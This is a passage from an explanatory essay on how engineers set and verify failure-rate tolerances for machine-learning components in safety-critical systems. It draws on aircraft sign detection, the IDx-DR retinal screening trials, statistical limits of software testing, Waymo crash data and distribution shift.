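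3. The network receives 12 pictures in the time available for a useful warning, which depends on the taxiing speed, the pilots' reaction time and the braking distance. Ordinary code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 pictures. The detector therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

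> P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. The probability of failure reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which reduces the probability to about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may fail in only 2 of 10,000 operations.

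This departs from normal practice in aviation, where engineers set numerical failure targets only for hardware. For software, they prescribe how rigorous the development process must be. Pai justifies the change with the argument from input frequencies that Ladkin and colleagues apply to deterministic programs.

The calculation's weak point is that it assumes misses are independent. Pai accepts that successive pictures from one camera are not independent, but argues that the assumption is harmless because it is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must still verify on realistic sequences. This defence works only if engineers test the limit for whole operations as well as the limit for single pictures. Suppose low sun makes the network miss all 12 pictures in one operation out of 1,000. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per picture, but causes five times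 the permitted number of failures. Pai calculates that the test of single pictures needs 26,393 independent samples, and even a perfect score on them would not replace the test of whole operations. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

The same method can justify the 1% limit for the pedestrian detector. Suppose society will tolerate one collision due to a missed pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. If a car has an encounter once every 1,000 hours and the driver fails to brake in time in one encounter out of 100, the detector is the last protection once every 100,000 hours. It may miss at most 1 in 100 of those pedestrians.

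In a driverless car, every encounter would depend on the detector. With the same rate of encounters and the same limit on collisions, it could miss only 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A miss rate that was acceptable in the other car would be a hundred times too high in this one, even with the same detector and the same measured accuracy.

The 1% also has to hold in the encounters where drivers fail. If darkness causes both the driver and the component to fail, as fog can with a component and its monitor, collisions could be far more frequent than the limit allows.

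### Contracts between components

A component's accuracy therefore does not determine whether the system is safe. Advocates of tolerances can accept this if each tolerance comes with the assumptions that make it sufficient. Herd and colleagues propose stating both in contracts. A component's contract states assumptions about the situation and guarantees a failure rate in each situation. One component's guarantee can then support an assumption in the next component's contract.

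For the car, the detector might guarantee to report the pedestrian in time in 99% of encounters in rain. The braking controller could assume a timely report and, given one, guarantee to stop the car in 99.9% of encounters. Together they would stop the car in at least 98.9% of encounters in rain. If engineers later replaced the detector with one that guaranteed only 95%, they could see which part of the safety argument no longer held.

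CUBICS is evidence only for contracts on single components, since Herd and colleagues leave combining them to future work. Combining statistical guarantees is harder than combining logical ones. A logical guarantee that holds for every input still holds when another component changes which inputs arrive, but a failure rate may not. For example, a controller that brakes earlier or steers differently changes the pictures that the detector receives.

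According to the National Academies, choosing an accuracy target means trading off the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. For instance, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and try again from closer. For this to work, the detector has to report its uncertainty accurately, so that identifications given a 99% probability are correct 99% of the time.

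However, the National Academies find that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They also warn that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the system will encounter. They still want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of waiting for investigators to study its accidents.

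### Three kinds of acceptance criterion

The derivations above start from a permitted rate of harm, which someone has to choose. An acceptance criterion, the threshold a system must meet before anyone may use it, usually takes one of three forms.

An absolute criterion is a number set in advance, such as one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers can divide it among components, and everyone can see whether a test result meets it. But choosing the number is a social judgement. The National Academies say that defining tolerable risk requires discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and that the answer depends on context. People accept more risk in a military aircraft than in an airliner, and the Wright brothers accepted more than passengers would today.

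A comparative criterion requires the system to perform at least as well as people do. It does not demand perfection from a machine that would replace fallible humans, and it adjusts to the difficulty of the task. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2023) compared how well software and a retina specialist detected diabetic damage to the retina, which can lead to blindness, in photographs from Indigenous Australians. The software missed eight cases of sight-threatening disease, but the specialist had also failed to recognise seven of them as sight-threatening. Judged by the reference diagnosis alone, the software made eight serious errors, but the comparison with the specialist suggests that most of those photographs were hard for anyone to read.

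It is less clear which humans should set the standard. The average for all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a system could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. A system can also do better overall while harming different people. If a driverless fleet halved the total number of deaths but doubled the number of children killed, few people would accept it just because the total fell. A fair comparison also requires the system and the human drivers to face the same roads and conditions, and comparing rates of rare accidents takes an enormous amount of driving.

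The remaining criterion, which British safety engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires developers to adopt a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a detector already meets its 1% limit and outperforms drivers, but a cheap radar would halve the remaining misses. The other two criteria would allow the maker to leave out the radar, but ALARP would probably require it. A test of the detector cannot show that it meets this criterion, because that depends on which alternatives exist and what they cost.

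The criteria work best together. An absolute limit can rule out systems that are too dangerous, whatever the cost of improving them. A comparison with people can show whether the change does more harm than good, and the duty to reduce risk further can stop makers from settling for the minimum.

### The IDx-DR trial

The best-known example of this kind of validation comes from medicine. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor interpreting them. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in primary care clinics, where its makers intended it to be used. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had completed a standard training course.

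The researchers needed a better diagnosis to compare with the system's answers. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each patient's retina and scans of its layers. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these on an established scale. A patient counted as having the disease if at least one eye was at level 35 or higher on that scale or had swelling at the centre of the retina.

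The trial set thresholds in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

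The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 on the basis of these results. It was the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis autonomously.

The evidence is stronger for specificity than for sensitivity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above its threshold, but the interval for sensitivity extends more than three percentage points below its threshold. Only 198 participants had the disease, and a system with a true sensitivity of 85% would score at least 87.2% in about one in five such trials. The trial met its preset criterion, but it did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%.

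The system missed about one patient with the disease in eight. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen to patients without the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that many people with diabetes go without screening, partly because eye specialists are scarce and patients miss appointments. If specialists found 95% of cases among the patients they saw, but saw only half of all patients, they would find 47.5% of all cases. A system with a sensitivity of 87.2% that reached 90% of patients would find about 78%. There is some evidence that such systems reach more people. In a randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. The benefit still depends on whether patients with a positive result get treatment, and *A Roadmap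 for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies in this field measure diagnostic accuracy, not patients' health.

### What later use has shown

Studies of IDx-DR in ordinary clinics have found sensitivities both above and below the trial's result. Much of the variation comes from choices that a good specification would have to settle.

A validation study must choose how to count patients for whom the system gives no answer. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024), the system rejected the pictures of 209 out of 1,350 patients (15%, compared with about 4% in the trial), and the researchers excluded those patients. Two specialists agreed with all 795 of the system's reports of no disease, but they judged the same pictures, so they could have missed disease that the pictures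 didn't show. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe disease among patients with usable pictures. Every sensitivity and specificity in that study fell when the researchers included patients with missing or unusable pictures.

Measured accuracy also depends on the standard of comparison. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with specialists' gradings of the same patients on two established scales. The software's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other, because the scales define that disease differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), agreement scores for six ophthalmologists ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement.

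That study also shows that high sensitivity can come with many false positives. IDx-DR identified 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but it flagged 332 patients in total, so more than half of its referrals would have been unnecessary. This result would look nearly perfect under a specification that limited only missed disease.

A different screening system shows how an average can hide a severe error. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that the system detected 78.9% of cases that needed referral but only 26.5% (9 of 34 eyes) of cases of diabetic macular edema, swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sharp vision. The sample is small, so the second figure is uncertain, but a separate limit on missed cases of macular edema would have exposed the problem.

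Developers also need to decide when a change to the system requires a new trial. When the maker of IDx-DR paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina, it paid for a new study at eight clinics rather than rely on the 2018 results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes that study, whose analysis the researchers registered publicly. Competitors have also followed the example of the 2018 trial. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three such trials of another system, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the system, which is a reason to value outside graders and thresholds fixed in advance.

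### Shaw's sufficient correctness and credentials

The results of the IDx-DR studies differ, as does their quality, and a single accuracy figure cannot represent them all. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University has proposed a format that could. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote for a software-engineering conference, Shaw (2026) asks her field to stop treating complete correctness as the normal goal. She argues that most software only needs "sufficient correctness", meaning it is good enough for its purpose. For each application, developers should choose the properties that matter and decide how much confidence each one needs. The required confidence rises with the consequences of failure, and with automation, because a person is then less likely to notice a problem and step in.

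Shaw reluctantly supports the statistical approach. She urges software engineers to learn to reason about statistical predictions as fluently as they do about logic, but she also calls the statistical basis of machine learning unsound and says it "does not permit rigorous reasoning". She cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the usual development process, in which engineers check each part against a precise specification before combining the parts.

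Shaw's claim about rigour is too strong if it covers failure rates. Pai's calculation and a confidence interval are both as rigorous as any other mathematics. The doubtful parts are the assumptions, such as that pictures are independent or that the test patients resemble future ones. Proofs that rely on a world model have the same weakness. But she is right that the results are harder to combine, as the unfinished work on contracts in CUBICS confirms.

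In place of a fixed specification, Shaw proposes a set of "credentials". Each entry has four fields: an attribute, its value, the credibility of that value and its provenance, meaning where it came from. Her example concerns latency, the delay before a program responds. One entry records the requirement, at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. Others record a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, an observation of 9 ± 5 with low credibility, and a human judgement that some interactions are risky. Applied to IDx-DR, the format might give:

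| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 85% | – | Requirement |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | High | Trial in US clinics |
| Sensitivity | 68% or 91%, depending on the scale | Medium | Dutch patients |
| Patients without a result | 15% | Medium | Records from one screening programme |

The credibility ratings are illustrative. Shaw suggests borrowing methods from systematic reviews to combine evidence of different quality, but she does not say when a value deserves a "high" rating or how much "medium" evidence should outweigh "high" evidence. She also wants a "field guide" that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and the confidence they provide, so that developers can work out how much confidence they can get within their budget. She presents both the guide and the method for choosing among techniques as open problems.

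Credentials are useful even without a rule for combining them. They keep requirements separate from measurements, let engineers add new results without deleting old ones, and put proofs, tests and expert opinions about a component in one place. For example, a developer could list the pedestrian detector's measured miss rate for children beside a proof that it ignores single stray pixels, without implying that either replaces the other.

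Tolerances and empirical validation cannot ensure that anyone has listed the right attributes. Shaw retells an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor and was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were after a fault. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, so the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated. The program could have scored perfectly on a test of how often it kept its valve settings after a fault.

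## How low a failure rate testing can establish

A tolerance is useful only if someone can check that a component meets it. In the earlier calculations, a pedestrian detector could miss 1 pedestrian in 100 if it backed up a human driver, but only 1 in 10,000 in a driverless car. Confirming the stricter limit takes a hundred times as much testing. Aviation limits are stricter still, and testing a finished system falls far short of confirming them.

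### The number of tests

Suppose that a component fails on a share ε of the inputs it meets in use, and that testers draw n inputs independently from its operational profile. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is the tolerance, a component that exceeds it must have at most a small chance, δ, of passing:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and for 99% it is 0.01:

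| Tolerance | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate per test is below ε, testers need about 3 ÷ ε tests without a failure, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The same rule works for failures per hour. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's equipment to occur less than once in a billion hours, and showing this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

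A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 inputs meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would fail at least one of the 2,995 tests 78% of the time. Even a component ten times better than the limit would fail at least one test in about a quarter of attempts.

Testing the detector that backs up a driver takes 299 encounters without a miss, and each subgroup with its own limit needs another 299. If a car has an encounter once every 1,000 hours, it would take about 300,000 hours of ordinary driving to supply 299 encounters. Testing the driverless car's detector would take 30 million hours, which is no less than it would take to test the original limit of one collision per 10 million hours directly. Deriving a tolerance for the detector therefore saves driving only if the testers can stage or simulate the encounters, and then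 they have to show that these resemble real ones.

### What one failure costs

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The electricity company volunteered to show that the software would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The target could be modest because a simpler system without software also protected the reactor. A simulator would generate 5,000 realistic demands, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence, and the software had to handle all of them.

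One failure would raise the number of demands required from 4,603 to 6,636, two would raise it to 8,403, and nine to 18,779. For a component with a known, tolerable error rate, it makes sense to plan for some failures. Software that fails once in 2,000 demands has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 without a failure, but just over a 50% chance of having nine or fewer failures in 18,779.

Regulators of critical software usually won't accept a known fault, however rare, so the makers have to repair the software and test it again. Littlewood and Wright object to repeating the original test, because any system will eventually pass by luck if it is retested enough times. Their rule takes into account all earlier testing, including the failure. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must handle 5,635 more without a failure, but if it fails on the last demand of the original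 test, 2,033 more are enough.

The rule assumes that the repair does not create new faults, which is hard to defend for a retrained network. A cautious assessor might therefore count the failure but not the passes before it. Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, this is the same as a failure on the first demand, and the new version would have to handle 6,634 more demands.

### Debugging and redundancy

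In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a failure would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies.

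Engineers can fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend, but reaching a very low rate this way takes too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its makers removed six bugs. Each repair cut the rate about fourfold. At that pace the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the makers can't repair a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the data, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

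Another shortcut is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could confirm the one-in-a-million rate for each version and calculate the rate of joint failures. But the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, which the testers would also have to establish. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures.

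Experiments can show that versions of a program don't fail independently, but they can't confirm independence at the reliability engineers need. In Knight and Leveson's study, the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, so joint failures were common enough to count, and the count ruled out independence. If the versions had been reliable enough for an aircraft, there would have been no joint failures to count.

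Butler and Finelli find that testing can establish their target failure rate for one class of system, those that act rarely. If a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, testers can compress centuries of such a system's use into a short time. At the target rate, the expected testing time before a failure is more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. This helps with emergency shutdown systems, but not with flight controls or a camera that takes several pictures a second. Checking each answer can also take longer than producing it.

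### Combining different kinds of evidence

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. They also know who wrote the software, which methods the team used and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how much this evidence can add to test results.

An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for t hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. From testing alone, the observer would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program a 50% chance of running for another billion.

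A development method's good record gives only limited confidence in its next product. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that the next product will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of not succeeding. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. A proof adds confidence that the code matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong.

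Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence supports somewhat stronger claims but does not close a gap of several powers of ten. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that no single program needs such high reliability. Under UK nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate systems.

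In a later newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintain that their basic message still holds, although cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated tests, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also correct a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, explaining that what testers can show depends on the system and the budget. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of one in 10 million demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor to one in a billion for a proposed newer British reactor.

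### Prior belief in software without faults

The same tests can support stronger claims if the analysis allows for the possibility that a program has no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously. The formula for n excludes this possibility because it treats every failure rate as possible except zero. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the probability that a program has no such fault its probability of perfection. The program's chance of surviving any number of future demands is at least as high as this probability.

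They illustrate the advantage with a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Even if testers could show that a critical system fails on only one flight in 10 million, the chance of no failure during the type's lifetime would be only 70%. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system contains no dangerous fault can claim that this chance is at least 90%.

Bayes' theorem determines how tests change such a belief. Let P₀ be the probability of perfection before testing, and suppose for simplicity that a faulty program would fail on a share q of demands. After n demands without a failure:

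> probability of perfection = P₀ ÷ (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose that the program has passed 2,995 tests. The result depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand:

| Belief before testing | Belief afterwards, if a faulty program fails 1 time in 1,000 | Belief afterwards, if a faulty program fails 1 time in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 50.7% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 1.0% |

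An assessor who starts out 50% sure that a program will never fail, and who expects any fault to cause frequent failures, can be 95% sure after the program passes its tests. "Never fails" is a far stronger claim than "fails less than once in 1,000 demands", but it rests on the same tests. If a fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 demands, however, passing the tests barely raises the assessor's confidence, because a faulty program would almost certainly have passed them too.

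An assessor who doesn't want to guess q can assume whichever value makes the prediction worst. With a starting belief of 50%, the program then has at least an 83% chance of passing as many demands again as it passed in the test, and at least a 52% chance of passing a hundred times as many. Under the rule from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion would put the second figure at 1%. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops cautious methods of this kind, which need only a few beliefs from the assessor instead of a complete set. For very long periods, though, the guaranteed figure falls close to the starting belief, so it depends almost entirely on the assessor's opinion rather than the tests.

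Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar result in 1993 without assuming perfection. They asked what an observer must believe in advance to give a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, after watching it run for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46% before watching the program at all.

The argument therefore depends on the basis for the starting belief that a program is free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini think a high starting probability is plausible for a program that does something very simple in a few lines, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, if people have checked it thoroughly. They also accept a high probability that a program is free of a particular kind of failure if a formal proof has excluded it. For most well-known software, they consider the chance of perfection negligible.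 Ideally, an assessor would know how often similar programs had turned out to be free of faults, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting those statistics.

A pedestrian detector has zero probability of being perfect, because its makers know that it misses people. Perfection is more credible for a narrow property that a verifier has proved, such as the rules for aircraft advice, where the remaining doubt concerns the verifier and the computer's arithmetic. It can also be credible for the conventional monitor around a learned component.

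The monitor lowers the failure rate that one can claim for the system. Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, showed that one can multiply the failure rate of a complex program by the probability that a simple backup is imperfect. If a network errs once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the monitor's software has a relevant fault, the pair should let through at most one error in 100,000 demands. This calculation doesn't require independent failures, because a perfect monitor has no difficult inputs to share with the network. Multiplying two failure rates would require independence, and fog can make both components fail together. But "perfect" has to cover everything the monitor needs to do its job, including a sensor that works in fog as well as flawless code.

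### The dispute over software statistics

Some engineers reject these calculations for any software, learned or not. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the standard model treats each run of a program like a toss of the same coin, with a fixed chance of success, and that most programs don't behave this way.

One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After 65,535 successful runs the counter is full, so the next run resets it to zero and is certain to give a wrong answer. In another example, a program mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours, by which time a statistician might have considerable confidence in it. It will then fail on February 29, 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal either fault, although in the usual formula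 this counts as a million hours of testing.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, defend the statistics. Their main argument, that uncertainty about which inputs will arrive makes even a deterministic program's failures uncertain, is the one that Ladkin later developed with Thimbleby and Thomas. But they attach strict conditions:

- The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test or the operating records.
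- Somebody must have detected and recorded every failure.
- The result of one run must not depend on what happened in earlier runs, or the program must return to a known starting state between them.

These conditions exclude both the counter and most of the records that companies bring to assessors. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client with about 100 million hours of failure-free logs for an operating system. An operating system retains state from startup to shutdown, so everything it receives in that time counts as one long input. Almost none of those inputs will occur again, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how the client could show that future use will match the logs. Hidden dependencies are another danger. One developer assured assessors that a program did not rely on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched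 on a jammer.

Both sides therefore agree that most operating histories prove less than their owners think, and that the mathematics can apply to something like a safety interlock that keeps no memory between uses. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for identical distributions, taken literally, would rule out almost everything else, but a small mismatch matters less for modest claims. If at most 1 input in 10,000 comes from conditions that the test left out, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 in 10,000. That increase would barely change a claim of "below 1 in 1,000", but it would leave a claim of one in a billion unsupported.

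This favours using statistics for learned components with failure tolerances like 1 in 100. A frozen detector that handles each picture separately has no counter that could overflow, although the code that tracks people between pictures does store information from earlier ones. The February 29 example is more worrying, because a detector tested only from March to November has not been tested on snow.

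The deeper disagreement is about what to do when testing can't support the required failure rate. Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and formal proof, as aviation does under its software guideline, DO-178. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under this guideline failed to implement its requirements correctly. Tudor's company sells a proof tool, and their paper reports a favourable trial of it. Littlewood and Strigini replied to this kind of argument in 2011 that anyone who claims one set of practices gives better assurance than another is making a claim about how often systems will fail, and so needs probabilities to defend it.

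The airliner record is impressive statistical evidence, but it concerns software with written requirements and leaves out accidents in which those requirements were the problem. Daniels and Tudor cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the software behaved as specified. Nobody can write the full requirement for a pedestrian detector, so the record gives little reason to think that a similar process would make one safe.

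### Driving as a test case

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

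Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since come close to the first of those distances while carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

#### Crashes and injuries

Evidence about injuries came much earlier than evidence about deaths, because injuries are far more common. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023, and found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is only about three crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles.

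*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a later study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types so that a good average doesn't hide a weakness in one of them. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results compared with human drivers: 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The percentages are less certain for rarer types of crash. If human drivers would have had 20 crashes of some type and Waymo had 3, the reduction would be 85%, but the 95% interval would run from 56% to 97%.

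This was the company's own analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has done an independent check. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. Given chance variation in the count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

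Classification errors could be larger than that. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while the rules required driverless car companies to report even a scraped underside. The researchers therefore had to judge which of the companies' crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept only 22% of them. But even if they had wrongly excluded as many of Waymo's driverless crashes as they kept, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 36% below the human one.

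The average also hides differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven little, the rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to the police may explain these differences, and argues that human drivers are too low a standard for comparison. The institute's president said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion. Companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

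A newer analysis of Waymo's cars covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Quartz also reports the criticism that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures therefore support claims only about mapped city roads.

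#### Fatal crashes

The "serious or fatal" figure mostly reflects serious injuries, which greatly outnumber deaths, so it is not good evidence about the death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths over that distance, confidence that their death rate is below the human rate would be just short of 95%.

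The record is not free of deaths if those caused by other drivers count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody would blame the software, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver who was hit was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include such crashes in both rates or exclude them from both. Counting one death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and counting two raises it to about 580 million.

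Fatal crash rates therefore can't yet be compared with any confidence, although they may be soon. Two deaths or fewer in 580 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one, and Waymo would have about an 87% chance of that result if its true rate were a fifth of the human rate. It drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million early in 2028. The required distance could be greater, because a fair benchmark for a city taxi would be lower than the human rate used here, which includes fast rural roads where crashes kill more often than on city streets.

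These totals also combine miles from many versions of the software. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after every change, unless the makers can justify keeping the earlier results. Applied strictly, that rule would leave almost no evidence about the version now on the road. Pooling all the miles assumes that no update made the software less safe. If one did, a crash rate averaged over several years could take a long time to show it.

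## Whether test results survive changed conditions and attack

A measured failure rate, such as the crash rate of Waymo's cars on mapped city roads, applies to the distribution of inputs the testers sampled, and it can change when the inputs change. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those in its training or tests. Weather, new customers and new equipment can cause it, and so can an attacker who deliberately looks for inputs that make the component fail.

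### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose that the pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% in night rain, and that every encounter belongs to one of these two conditions. If night rain accounts for 1% of encounters:

> overall miss rate = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

If the maker then sells the car in a rainy northern city, where night rain accounts for 20% of encounters:

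> overall miss rate = 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

The miss rate rises sevenfold and exceeds a 1% limit, although nobody has changed the detector. The original test would probably not have revealed this risk, because only about three of the 299 encounters needed to check the limit would have been in night rain, and the detector would have had an 86% chance of handling all three correctly.

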